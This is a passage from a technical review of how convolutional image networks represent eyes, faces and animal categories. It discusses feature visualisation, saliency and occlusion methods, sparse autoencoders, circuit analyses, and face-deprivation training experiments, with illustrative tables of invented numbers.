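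2. Record the activations of a late layer for each image, and reduce them to a point on a two-dimensional map where similar images are close together.
3. Divide the points into clusters (ten, for the output units).
4. Average the 15 images nearest to the centre of each cluster, and start activation maximisation from this blurry average instead of noise.

For the class "movie theater", the method produced images of rows of seats, a stage, and the outside of the building by day and by night. Units in the first two layers had no clearly different facets, and the differences grew from the third layer upwards. The method would suit a unit that responds to both human and animal faces, since each could get its own image. But people would have to appear among the 1,000 images collected in the first step, which are those that activate the unit most strongly.

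Borowski and colleagues found that synthetic images help people understand a unit less than photographs do. Their participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, ten points lower than with photographs. Synthetic images are supposed to have the advantage of isolating the cause of a response, for example an eye rather than the whole face around it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and chose the one that would activate the unit more. They were right about 67% of the time with synthetic images, which was slightly better than the 60% they achieved with no pictures to guide them, and no better than with photographs.

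Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, raise a deeper objection, that networks process synthetic images differently from photographs. They made a synthetic image for each output unit of GoogLeNet and compared its activations at every layer with those for photographs of the same class. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and two of different classes score 0. The synthetic images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. So a synthetic cat activates the "cat" unit, but in the middle layers its activations resemble those for photographs of cats about as little as activations for photographs of other classes do. Eye-like features probably belong to those middle layers. However, Geirhos and colleagues tested only images made for output units. An image made for a middle unit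 has fewer layers in which its activations can diverge from those for photographs, so it may be more faithful.

They also altered the network so that visualising its output units produced arbitrary images, such as the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. This is possible because the highest point of a function reveals very little about the rest of it. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks, even someone who has the images with the highest and lowest possible activation, and knows both values, cannot reliably tell whether another image's activation is closer to the top or the bottom without knowing much more about the unit. They recommend using synthetic images together with real photographs to come up with hypotheses, then testing the hypotheses by other means.

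### Features within species and likeness between them

*Insights and approaches using deep learning to classify wildlife* (Miao, Gaynor and colleagues, 2019) is one of the few studies to examine both localised features and the grouping of categories in the same network. The researchers used 111,467 pictures of 20 species from motion-triggered cameras in Gorongosa National Park, Mozambique. Their VGG-16 identified the species correctly in 87.5% of cases.

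They first applied guided Grad-CAM to single pictures. For a nyala, a striped antelope, guided backpropagation alone highlighted the stripes, legs and tree branches, while guided Grad-CAM kept mainly the stripes. For baboons, the highlights were on faces and tails. Members of the team then compared the highlights on nine pictures per species with the features that people use to identify the animals. They scored the overlap from 0 to 1 with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, and the average was 0.69. They call this comparison informal, which is accurate because the human judges knew what the network had highlighted.

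Next they searched the last convolutional layer for units whose activation carried the most information about each species, and collected the nine image patches that activated each unit most. For porcupines, the most informative unit responded to palm plants, which were in the background of most porcupine pictures. The second responded to quills and the third to bodies with faces. One unit for the reedbuck, another antelope, responded to branch-like structures, including tree limbs and horns.

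Miao and colleagues averaged the activations of a late layer over 300 pictures of each species and built a tree that joins the species with the closest averages. The tree grouped most antelopes together. It also grouped the warthog and bushpig with the porcupine, a rodent that is not closely related to pigs. The tree evidently reflects visual similarity more than ancestry.

The study does not show that antelopes are close together in the tree because the network has found horns and body markings, since nothing in it links the highlighted features to the tree. Guided Grad-CAM shows the features that distinguish a nyala from the other 19 species, and by definition it does not share those features with them. Species could also be close because their photos have similar backgrounds, if they live in the same habitat or walked past the same cameras. When the researchers repeated the work with ResNet-50,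 the highlighted features were similar but the tree was somewhat different, so the highlights alone do not determine which species end up close together.

### Highlighting only what two images share

The wildlife study has no method for finding which features make a given pair of images alike. Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024) developed one in *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* to help explain why certain regions of the macaque visual cortex that respond mainly to bodies also respond to some objects. The method takes a neuron that responds mainly to one category, an image from outside that category that also excites it, and a set of images from inside the category. It returns the outside image next to the most similar inside image, with the shared features highlighted in both.

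The first step is to model the neuron. The researchers run the inside images through a convolutional network and record the activations $a_i$ of a late layer. They then fit weights $w_i$ so that the sum

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i a_i w_i$$

comes as close as possible to the neuron's recorded responses. A large weight means that the neuron's response depends heavily on that feature. The fitting procedure favours weights of zero, so most features drop out.

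The second step chooses the inside image. Each activation is multiplied by its weight, and the similarity of two images is the cosine similarity of the weighted lists:

$$s(x_1, x_2) = \frac{\sum_i (a_{1,i} w_i)(a_{2,i} w_i)}{\lVert a_1 \odot w \rVert \, \lVert a_2 \odot w \rVert}$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists item by item, and the double bars mean the length of a list treated as a vector. Two images may look different overall but still score close to 1 if they agree on the few features that affect the neuron most. The inside image with the highest score becomes the partner.

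In the third step, backpropagation calculates a saliency map for every feature in each of the two images. The researchers smooth these maps, scale each to length 1, and add them up with the weights

$$\beta_i = \frac{w_i^2 \; a_{\text{out},i} \; a_{\text{in},i}}{\lVert w \odot a_{\text{out}} \rVert \; \lVert w \odot a_{\text{in}} \rVert}$$

If a feature is missing from either image, one of the activations is zero, so $\beta_i$ is also zero and the feature does not show up in the result. The same happens if the feature does not affect the neuron.

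Suppose a neuron in the toy network from section 2 prefers animals, and its fitted weights are 1 for the eye-like channel, 0.5 for fur and 0 for metal edges. The outside image shows a person, and its partner shows a dog.

| | Eye-like | Fur | Metal edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation, person | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Activation, dog | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Weight in the neuron model | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Highlighting weight β | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0 |

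An ordinary gradient map of the neuron's predicted response would give fur half as much weight as eyes, even though the person has hardly any fur. With the new weights, fur gets about a fortieth as much weight as eyes, and the highlights in both pictures fall almost entirely on the eyes.

The weights β add up to the similarity *s*, here 0.95. Each feature's map has length 1, so the length of the combined map can't exceed *s* if no activation is negative. Two images with little in common therefore produce faint maps, and the researcher is less likely to mistake noise for meaning.

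Cosine similarity does not depend on how strong the activations are. The toy car, with an eye-like activation of only 0.1 and no fur, has a similarity of 0.93 to the dog, although the neuron would barely respond to the car. The method therefore makes sense only for outside images that excite the neuron. β also contains the square of $w_i$, which removes the sign of the weight, so a shared feature that suppresses the neuron gets the same highlight as one that excites it.

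Lappe and colleagues recorded from two body-selective regions in two macaques, using electrodes whose channels each pick up several nearby neurons. The monkeys first saw 475 pictures of a computer-generated macaque in 45 poses. For each channel, the researchers fitted a model to predict its responses from the activations of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and made robust to tiny image changes designed to fool it. They then used the models to predict responses to 6,857 objects. For each channel, they selected a set that included the objects with the highest and lowest predicted responses, and showed these to the monkeys.

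Predicted and recorded responses to the objects had a statistically significant positive correlation in 93.7% of channels in the posterior region and 95.3% in the anterior region. The models had learned only from pictures of the monkey, so the features that predict responses to bodies also help predict responses to objects. Choosing objects with extreme predictions probably made a correlation easier to detect, but it can't create one if the models have learned nothing that applies to objects. All pictures had the same plain grey background, which rules out the palm-tree problem of the wildlife study.

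The highlights mostly covered parts of bodies rather than whole bodies. Long, extended parts of objects matched arms and shoulders, and other objects matched tails, heads or torsos. Compact objects matched the crouching monkey, which conflicts with an earlier description of body neurons as preferring spiky things. One object excited two channels for different reasons. The highlighted part resembled a leg for one channel and a torso for the other. Some objects that strongly excited a channel shared no visible feature with any of its preferred bodies, and their maps were faint, as the bound predicts. In those cases, the neurons may respond to something the monkey pictures did not contain or the model did not capture.

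The examples come from channels where the model predicted object responses well (a correlation above 0.4). Lappe and colleagues selected them to show a wide range of features, so the examples do not indicate how common each kind of match is. The highlights also show which parts the model of the neuron responds to, and the neuron itself may respond to different ones. The researchers suggest testing this by showing the monkeys the highlighted fragments alone.

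The method isn't specific to bodies or brains. In additional tests, it highlighted plausible shared parts for six artificial neurons, which preferred airplanes, lamps, chairs, bodies, pots and plants. It is easier to apply to a unit in a network, because the researcher doesn't have to estimate the weights. The class score in section 1 is already a weighted sum of activations, so the weights for "beagle" could replace *w*. Given a photograph of a person with an unusually high beagle score, the method would find the most similar beagle and show whether the likeness is in the eyes, the outline of the head or the lawn behind them.

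### Directions instead of units

Most of the methods so far visualise single units, but these often mix several concepts (section 2), which makes them a less natural thing to visualise. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) notes that this mixing occurs in transformers as well as convolutional networks. For example, a unit might respond to human faces and, for unrelated reasons, to wet fur. It would be active for both people and wet dogs, so a search for shared features would wrongly pick it out, even though it responds to something different in each.

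The leading explanation is superposition. A layer with 512 channels can represent more than 512 features if each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a combination of activations across many channels. The directions overlap somewhat, but this causes little confusion as long as few features are present at once. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, looked for such directions in an early layer of a ResNet-50 by clustering its activations. They scored each direction by how similar the images that activated it most were, and the directions scored higher than the layer's 256 units.

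Units are still more meaningful than random directions, though less meaningful than well-chosen ones. *Network Dissection* (2017) rotated the space of activations in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, replacing its 256 units with random directions. The further the space was rotated, the fewer directions matched a recognisable concept.

Dictionary learning is a way to pick them well. It looks for a set of directions, the dictionary, such that adding up just a few of them reproduces the layer's activations for any image. A sparse autoencoder does this with a small extra network, which turns the activations *x* into a longer list *z* and then back into an approximation of *x*:

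$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU is the step that replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of *z*:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) explains that the penalty makes features compete, since each must improve the reconstruction enough to offset the penalty on its size. Most entries of *z* end up at zero for any given image. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction that the researcher can visualise in the same ways as a unit.

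The best evidence that this helps people comes from *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), which recruited 560 participants for three versions of Borowski and colleagues' task. The researchers took 80 units of ResNet-50, collected the 300 images that activated each one most, and used a dictionary method to split the activations into directions. For each unit, they kept the direction that was most often the strongest. In all three experiments, participants identified the matching image more accurately for directions than for units, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. The advantage remained in the second experiment, which made it harder to succeed just by noticing that all the strong images showed, say, monkeys.

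Setting a direction to zero also generally lowered the class score more than setting a unit to zero did. This may be partly because removing a direction changes many units at once.

Recent applications have mostly moved to transformers and to other subjects. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) converts the 768 activations for each patch of an aircraft photograph into 8,192 sparse features. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* warns that galleries of top images can also fail for transformers, because some of their features do not correspond to any one place in the image.

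The sparsity penalty can hide features that people and animals share. Suppose a dog's eye produces a pattern made of a general eye direction and an equally strong, orthogonal dog direction, each of length 1. Using both adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A single direction of length 1 that points halfway between them reproduces the same pattern with a value of 1.41. If the dictionary has room, training will therefore push it towards separate directions for dogs' eyes and human eyes instead of a general one that both could use. A search for a direction active in both categories would then find nothing, even though the network's own activations share an eye component. The two narrow directions would still have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so researchers who use these dictionaries need to compare the directions with one another as well as the images that activate them.

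## Eye, head and face detectors and how they arise

Researchers have traced eye and head detectors from layer to layer most closely in InceptionV1, the network that earlier sections call GoogLeNet. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied its individual units and the weights that connect them. They call a set of connected units and their weights a circuit. A circuit shows what a face-like feature is built from, and therefore which of those components a human face could contain as well as a dog's.

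### From curves to a dog's head

A positive weight in a filter's grid means that activity in an earlier unit at that position raises the later unit's activation, and a negative weight means that this activity lowers it. One car detector in InceptionV1 has positive weights from window units at the top of the grid and from wheel units at the bottom, so it responds to windows above wheels.

Eye detectors are built up from simpler features, starting with the edges and colour contrasts that take up most of the first layer. The third layer has units that detect lines, corners and tiny curves, and one that detects a tiny circle. Small-circle units become common in the fourth layer. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows how the weights produce them. Each curve detector excites the circle unit from the position where its curve would lie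 on the circle. The same pattern of weights recurs two layers later, where larger curves combine into a larger circle.

Some units in the fourth layer respond to eyes, but they are hardly more than small-circle detectors and would probably also respond to a shirt button or a berry. The fifth layer adds crude detectors for very small heads and for fur that parts like hair on a person's head. Recognisable parts of objects appear in the sixth layer. The catalogue of units that accompanies *Feature Visualization*, an article on activation maximisation, labels one sixth-layer unit "dog eyes".

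Such labels are guesses. The photographs that most strongly activate another unit in the sixth layer show animal faces, but the synthetic image in *Feature Visualization* suggests that the unit responds to snouts. If so, the unit probably does not help the network group people with animals.

InceptionV1 has many units for parts of dogs because it has to tell so many breeds apart. Some respond to heads facing left and others to heads facing right. Olah and colleagues followed these two groups through three layers and found that they inhibit each other at each step. Both groups then excite a set of units that respond to a dog's head facing either way.

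A simplified version shows what the inhibition achieves. Let *L* and *R* be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, and let *H* be the activation of the final head unit:

$$L' = \max(0, L - R), \qquad R' = \max(0, R - L), \qquad H = L' + R'$$

With invented numbers, the results are:

| Picture | L | R | L′ | R′ | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head facing left | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
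| Head facing right | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Eyes, fur and snout in a jumble | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The head unit responds to both directions but not to the jumble. If it added *L* and *R*, the jumble would excite it most, at 1.8 compared with 1.2 for a real head. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had produced this arrangement, since a unit that ignored the positions of the parts would have been much simpler.

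A dog looking straight into the camera would also score zero in the toy version, because it gives equal evidence for both directions. In the real network, parts of heads also influence the later head units directly, without going through the left-facing and right-facing groups. This may be how the later units respond to frontal views. Any overlap with human faces probably depends more on these direct connections, since people usually face the camera in portraits.

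The evidence for the dog-head circuit is good but less complete than for curves. Olah and colleagues tested their account of curve detectors in seven ways. In one, they set all the weights by hand and got units that behaved much like the originals. For dog heads they had visualisations, example photographs and the weights, but had not yet done their planned test of editing the weights. They also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, but they call their evidence that different networks learn the same features anecdotal. Because that evidence covers only simple features, the dog-head circuit may be peculiar to InceptionV1.

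There is no equally detailed published circuit for a human head in this network. Olah and colleagues' findings about people suggest that the network separates humans from dogs as well as grouping them together. They found human and dog versions of some features, just as they found separate features for dog heads with long and short snouts. They also found two units that respond to a human beside an animal, one when the human is on the left and the other when the human is on the right. Human detectors excite these units from the human's side and inhibit them from the animal's side, while other units, mainly dog detectors, do the reverse. By this depth, evidence for a dog counts against a human at the same place in the picture. Any eye-like feature that humans and dogs share must therefore contribute earlier in the network, or alongside units that tell the two apart.

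Some units in InceptionV1 respond to unrelated things. One late unit responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The synthetic images for this unit show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, so Olah and colleagues reject the explanation that it responds to cars because headlights look like eyes. In another example, a mid-to-late layer has a clean car detector, and the next layer spreads the car feature over units that mainly detect dogs. This is superposition (section 3), so dogs and cars can excite the same unit without sharing a feature.

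### A unit for human, cat and lion faces

The clearest case of a shared face-like feature is a channel in a network almost identical to AlexNet. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) introduced a program that displays every channel's activation live while a person moves in front of a webcam. Channel 151, one of 256 in the last convolutional layer, became active wherever there was a face. It tracked the researchers' faces through changes in size, pose, lighting and surroundings, and it also responded to a cat's face and to lions' faces in a photograph.

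The nine training images that activate this channel most strongly all show human faces. A researcher who relied on the gallery alone would have called it a human-face detector and missed its response to animals, which is the problem with galleries described in section 3. Testing other pictures revealed that response.

Two neighbouring channels in the same layer differ from the one that covers the faces of several species. Channel 111 responded strongly to the cat's face and seems specific to cats, because its synthetic images show catlike fur and ears and its top nine images are all of cats. Channel 2 responds most to dogs' faces but also fired for the flowers on a blanket.

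It is unclear how much channel 151 contributes to grouping people with animals. Yosinski and colleagues show pictures of its activation rather than measurements across many images, and they chose the channel because it was striking. A lion and a person might both activate it while differing on most of the other 255 channels. Given the flowers, the channel might be responding to a simpler pattern that faces happen to contain, although a very simple pattern is unlikely because the channel tolerates changes in pose and lighting.

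### Counting face units in VGG16

Malakhova, in *Representation of categories in filters of deep neural networks* (2018), examined every layer of an ImageNet-trained VGG16. She collected 300 images from the internet in four categories: human faces, dogs, cars, and objects that look like faces. The face-like objects, such as clouds or household objects with apparent eyes and a mouth, came from pictures that users had tagged "i see face".

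For each image, she took the highest value in each filter's activation map. She then rescaled these values separately for each filter, so that its weakest response to any of the images became 0 and its strongest became about 1:

$$A_N = \frac{A - \min(A)}{\max(A) - \min(A) + \epsilon}$$

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A filter's selectivity for a category is the share of its total rescaled activation that comes from that category's images:

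$$\text{Selectivity} = \frac{\sum A_C}{\sum A_N + \epsilon}$$

The numerator adds up the rescaled activations for the category, and the denominator adds them up for all images. A filter that responds only to faces has a selectivity of 1 for faces. With four categories of equal size, a filter that responds equally to everything has a selectivity of 0.25 for each. Some invented filters show how the index behaves:

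| Filter | Faces | Illusory faces | Dogs | Cars | Selectivity for faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Prefers human faces | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Shared by people and dogs | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.44 |

The shared filter responds more strongly to human faces than the filter above it does, but its selectivity is lower because half of its response is to dogs. A perfect detector of human and dog faces could not score above 0.5 for either category if both had the same number of images. The index therefore gives lower scores to the units that would explain the human-animal grouping. A simple remedy would be to add a filter's scores for faces and dogs, which would give the shared filter the higher score, 0.89 against 0.75.

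Malakhova reports the proportion of selective filters in each layer, using a threshold of 0.01 that the paper does not explain. As the paper defines its selectivity index, a filter would fall below 0.01 for faces only if they accounted for less than a hundredth of its activation, and every filter in the table exceeds 0.01 for all four categories. If the threshold applied to that index, almost every filter would count as selective for every category, and the proportions would hardly vary. They do vary, so the threshold probably applies to some other quantity, perhaps the excess over an equal share. Her results are safer to use for comparing layers and categories than as absolute counts.

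Filters selective for cars and illusory faces were very common in the lower layers, which Malakhova thinks may reflect distinctive image statistics in those pictures. Filters selective for dogs outnumbered those for human faces, as expected with so many dog breeds in the training set. Most face-selective units were in the fully connected layers near the output. Among the convolutional layers, the last one in the fourth block and all three in the fifth had a substantial share of category-specific detectors.

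This late concentration fits the findings in section 2 that people separate from animals near the top of a network. It is weak evidence of where people and animals share features, since a filter can score high for faces only if it responds less to dogs. The lower layers may still contain many eye-like filters that respond to both.

### Faces in the training photographs

Training produces face units without a face label because detecting faces helps the network predict other labels. Units for other objects can arise in the same way. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes a VGG-16 trained only to name scenes, without object labels. One of its units responded much more strongly to 1,000 pictures of aeroplanes than to 1,000 pictures of other things, presumably because an aeroplane is good evidence of an airfield.

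Yosinski and colleagues explain channel 151 by noting that a face in a training photograph is partial evidence about what else is in the picture. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis give an example from the other end of the network in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*. Their method groups image regions that produce similar activations, then estimates how much each group contributes to groups in later layers and to the final answer. For VGG16's class "tow truck", one group that strongly influenced the answer consisted of background regions, including roads, trees, the car being towed and people.

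*The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether AlexNet still develops face units when faces are removed from its training photographs. The researchers screened ImageNet with a face detector. Two people then checked the images and discarded any that either thought contained the face of a human, an ape or a monkey, or a humanlike cartoon or artefact. After dropping classes with fewer than 640 images left, the researchers trained a new AlexNet on the remaining 662,619 images in 736 classes.

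They then looked for face channels in the last convolutional layer, using pictures of faces and of 204 kinds of object. A channel qualified if it responded more strongly to faces than to any kind of object, by a statistically significant margin. The ordinary AlexNet had four such channels and the deprived one had two. Five more deprived networks, trained from different random starting weights, each had one or two.

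The deprived network's face channels were much less specific. On average, faces excited them 1.29 times as strongly as the next-best category, compared with 3.63 times in the ordinary AlexNet. Xu and colleagues also calculated how broadly each channel responds:

$$S = \frac{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i / n\right)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^2 / n}$$

where $r_i$ is the channel's average response to category *i*, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and *n* is the number of categories. Equal responses to all categories give 1, and a response to only one gives 1/*n*. The averages were 0.71 for the deprived network and 0.25 for the ordinary one. "Face channel" is thus a generous name for what the deprived network had learned, since its two channels responded to a wide range of objects and only slightly more to faces.

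The deprived network still had most of the information needed to recognise faces. Xu and colleagues trained a new classifier on its last convolutional layer, and it distinguished faces from objects with 86.5% accuracy, compared with 93.9% for the ordinary AlexNet. The gap was smaller with a ResNet-18, at 92.9% against 96.0%. The deprived AlexNet was slightly better at telling 133 people apart (69.3% against 65.9%). Xu and colleagues suggest this is because its activations for different faces were less alike.

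Part of the loss of specificity may be due to the smaller training set rather than the absence of faces. The deprived network was trained on about half as many images as the ordinary one and on 264 fewer classes, and Xu and colleagues did not train a control network on an equally reduced set that still contained faces.

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) describes a milder intervention that avoids this problem by keeping all the images and blurring only the faces. The researchers used MILAN, a system that writes a short description of what activates a unit, on 12 networks that Yang and colleagues had trained on their face-blurred ImageNet. They checked by hand every unit whose description mentioned a face, head, nose, eyes or mouth. They found 142 units selective for human faces in the blurred networks, about two thirds of the 213 they found in ordinary networks.

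Hernandez, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the models trained on blurred faces "have never seen a human face before". This is true only in a narrow sense, because a blurred face still has hair above it and shoulders below, so a network can learn where heads are and roughly what shape they have. The networks could also have learned about eyes and noses from dogs, whose faces were not blurred, and then responded to the same parts in people.

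### Transfer from animal faces

The face-deprived AlexNet was also trained on images of many animals, because Xu and colleagues removed apes and monkeys but not dogs, cats or lions. If eye-like and head-like features learned from these animals also respond to people, they would account for the surviving face channels, and these shared features could group people with animals.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, tested this by removing the animals as well. They started from Caltech-256, which has 256 categories and is much smaller than ImageNet. Eight assistants removed 12 categories related to humans and any people in the remaining 244. They also identified 48 categories with animals and stray animals in other categories. The researchers then trained five network designs from scratch twice, once with the animals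 and once without.

Next, they froze each network except for its final layer and retrained that layer to separate 12,880 pictures of faces from 12,658 pictures of objects. The average accuracy of networks trained without any pictures of animals was only about three percentage points lower than that of the others. Networks can therefore learn the features needed to separate human faces from objects by training on objects alone.

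The success of the retrained final layer does not prove that the network had units for eyes or heads, because that layer is in effect a linear probe that has seen thousands of faces. The object pictures also came from Caltech-256 and the faces from a different collection, so the layer may have learned some other difference between the two sources, such as how crowded the pictures are.

The results with new pictures support this suspicion. When Zhao and colleagues showed the Caltech-trained networks ordinary objects from a third collection, they called between 11% and 41% of them faces. The researchers then showed them 300 pictures of illusory faces and subtracted this false-alarm rate. The table gives the remaining effect in percentage points:

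| Network | Trained with animals | Trained without animals |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet169 | 9 | 11 |
| ResNet101 | 13 | 5 |
| VGG16 | 6 | 3 |
| VGG13 | 6 | 6 |
| VGG11 | 6 | 2 |

Without animals in the training set, the average effect fell from 8 points to 5.4. The effect was no longer statistically significant in VGG16 and VGG11, and the drop itself was significant only in ResNet101. Turning real faces upside down gave a similar result. Animals in the training set increased the performance loss from inversion by 1.5 points on average, but by 8.7 points in ResNet101. Animal faces thus seem to make networks somewhat more sensitive to the arrangement of a face, though how much depends heavily on the network's design.

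An earlier experiment in the same paper used PyTorch's standard ImageNet networks and found illusory-face effects of 7 to 14 points, with far fewer false alarms. These networks were probably trained on many photos of people with unblurred faces, so the results are not evidence about where face features come from. Zhao and colleagues describe the networks as having no experience of human faces, because ImageNet's organisers blurred the faces in 2021. But PyTorch was distributing ImageNet-trained networks well before then, and Xu and colleagues used two of them as examples of networks with normal experience of faces.

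Even the better-controlled experiment does not rule out the transfer explanation for ImageNet. It shows that a network can develop face channels without animal faces, but a network trained on many of them may still use them. A stronger test would remove all human and animal faces from a training set as large as ImageNet and count the face channels that still develop.

### General features and untrained networks

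If networks can separate faces from objects without having seen people or animals, the useful features may not be specific to faces, an explanation Xu and colleagues favour. A trained network detects many curves, circles, textures and symmetrical shapes, and some combination of them will fit almost any new category, including faces.

*Face neurons encode nonsemantic features* (2022) reports something similar in the brain. The study used a generative network to evolve images that strongly excited neurons known to respond to faces. Human participants consistently judged these images to be different from real faces, and only slightly more face-like than images evolved for other neurons. In natural photographs, however, the neurons were more active when people found the picture more face-like. So a neuron, or a unit in a network, can reliably indicate faces in everyday photographs while responding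 to visual patterns that people would not see as a face.

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) claim in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* that face-selective units exist before any training. They gave AlexNet random weights and showed it grey pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. In the last convolutional layer, an average of 250 units responded significantly more to faces than to the other pictures.

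Baek and colleagues count every position in a channel's map as a separate unit, whereas other researchers count whole channels. That layer therefore has 43,264 units, and the 250 face units are about 0.6% of them. With a significance threshold of 0.001 and no correction for the number of tests, up to about 43 units could pass by chance. The 250 exceed that number, but they were spread over the filters rather than concentrated in a few. The same filter could prefer faces at one position and not at another, which would be odd for a face detector. A more likely explanation is that the faces were all aligned, so a filter at a fixed position always received roughly the same part of a face.

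Baek and colleagues ran several checks that count against the simplest version of this objection. Face units responded less to scrambled faces, and to images that kept the texture of a face without its layout, than to intact faces. They also responded more to faces than to other images in other image sets, and continued to respond to faces across a fairly wide range of shifts, rotations and changes in size. In one network, a classifier that used only the 465 face units detected faces about as well as one that used all 43,264 units.

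The network with 465 face units also had 772 units selective for horns, 107 for flowers and 63 for chairs, so faces were not special. Baek and colleagues tested the 1,000 ImageNet classes and found selective units for 39. Classes whose pictures produced tightly clustered activations tended to have more such units (a correlation of 0.59). On this view, faces have selective units because their layout is simple and varies little from picture to picture. The same would be true of the gazania, a daisy-like flower that also had selective units. However, the existence of these units is in doubt, since a search for selective units in untrained networks failed in 2026 (see the section on lookalike objects).

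The effect of training on the face units is more relevant to ImageNet networks. Baek and colleagues trained the network on 500 ImageNet classes without recognisable faces, on ordinary ImageNet, and on ImageNet with their face pictures added. Selectivity fell in the first two cases and rose in the third, and there were fewer face units after training than before. Xu and colleagues did find highly selective face channels in an ordinary AlexNet, but they selected the few channels that responded more strongly to faces than to any kind of object, whereas Baek and colleagues averaged over thousands of mostly weak units. Training on ImageNet could easily weaken the typical unit's face preference while producing a few units with a strong one.

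General features and specialised face units should affect category grouping differently. Xu and colleagues compared activations for faces with activations for bowling pins, which were not a class in either of their networks. In the face-deprived network, face activations were more similar to bowling pin activations and less similar to one another than in the normal network. A network that recognises faces only by general features therefore represents them as more like ordinary objects, and experience with faces makes their activations more alike and more distinct from those for bowling pins. The comparison did not include animals, so it does not show whether experience with faces also makes activations for human faces more similar to those for dog faces.

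## Covering or altering faces and eyes in the image

Image ablation tests whether a network depends on a feature such as eyes. A researcher covers, blurs or replaces that part of the image and measures how the network's response changes.

### Occlusion maps

The simplest version is occlusion mapping, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced for convolutional networks alongside their method of tracing activations back to pixels. The researcher records the response to the intact photograph, places a small grey square in one corner, runs the altered photograph through the network and notes the difference. The square then moves along a little, and the procedure repeats until every part of the picture has had its turn. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the value for a patch *p* as

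$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(\mathcal{P}_p(x))$$

where *f* is the response, *x* is the intact image and $\mathcal{P}_p(x)$ is the image with the patch replaced. On a map of these values, high points mark the parts that raise the response and negative ones mark parts that lower it.

Suppose a photograph shows a beagle's face in front of a lawn. An eye-like unit has a value of 0.90 at the left eye, 0.85 at the right eye and zero elsewhere. The researcher can summarise the unit's map by its highest value or by its sum, and can also record the probability that the network gives to "beagle". With invented numbers:

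| Square covers | Highest value in the map | Sum of the map | Probability of "beagle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 1.75 | 0.80 |
| Lawn | 0.90 | 1.75 | 0.80 |
| Nose | 0.90 | 1.75 | 0.60 |
| Left eye | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Right eye | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Both eyes | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |

If the researcher uses the highest value, the occlusion map is almost blank over the eyes, because the uncovered eye still produces a high value. The sum, which Zeiler and Fergus used, avoids this problem. The class probability doesn't, since covering the eyes one at a time lowers it by 0.06 and 0.05, but covering both lowers it by 0.35. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that, in general, occlusion measures only what a patch adds when the rest of the image is visible and ignores all other combinations. Covering the image with a small square can therefore make paired features such as eyes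 look unimportant.

One of Zeiler and Fergus's examples shows a Pomeranian with a ball. The network predicts "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but "tennis ball" when the square covers the dog's face but not the ball. Another picture contains several objects, including a dog. The most active unit in the last convolutional layer responds to faces, yet the probability of the correct class depends mainly on the dog. The occlusion maps for a face unit and a class score can therefore differ greatly for the same photograph.

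In *Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes*, Bonner and Epstein (2018) made such maps for single units of a network trained to classify scenes. They used an 11-by-11 patch of random pixels and outlined the area where the change in activation was at least 10% of its peak. Their units responded to features such as the junction of a wall and a floor. The same procedure could be used to test a suspected eye unit. If the outlines fell on the eyes in pictures of both people and dogs, this would be good evidence that the unit responds to the same part in both.

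### Masking the same part of several dogs

Zeiler and Fergus also tested whether a network treats the left eye of one dog as corresponding to the left eye of another. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and masked the same part of the face in each. For image *i* and layer *l*, they calculated the change in the layer's activations,

$$\epsilon_i^l = x_i^l - \tilde{x}_i^l$$

where $x_i^l$ comes from the original image and $\tilde{x}_i^l$ from the masked one. They then compared the directions of change between every two photographs:

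$$\Delta_l = \sum_{i \neq j} \mathcal{H}\big(\text{sign}(\epsilon_i^l), \text{sign}(\epsilon_j^l)\big)$$

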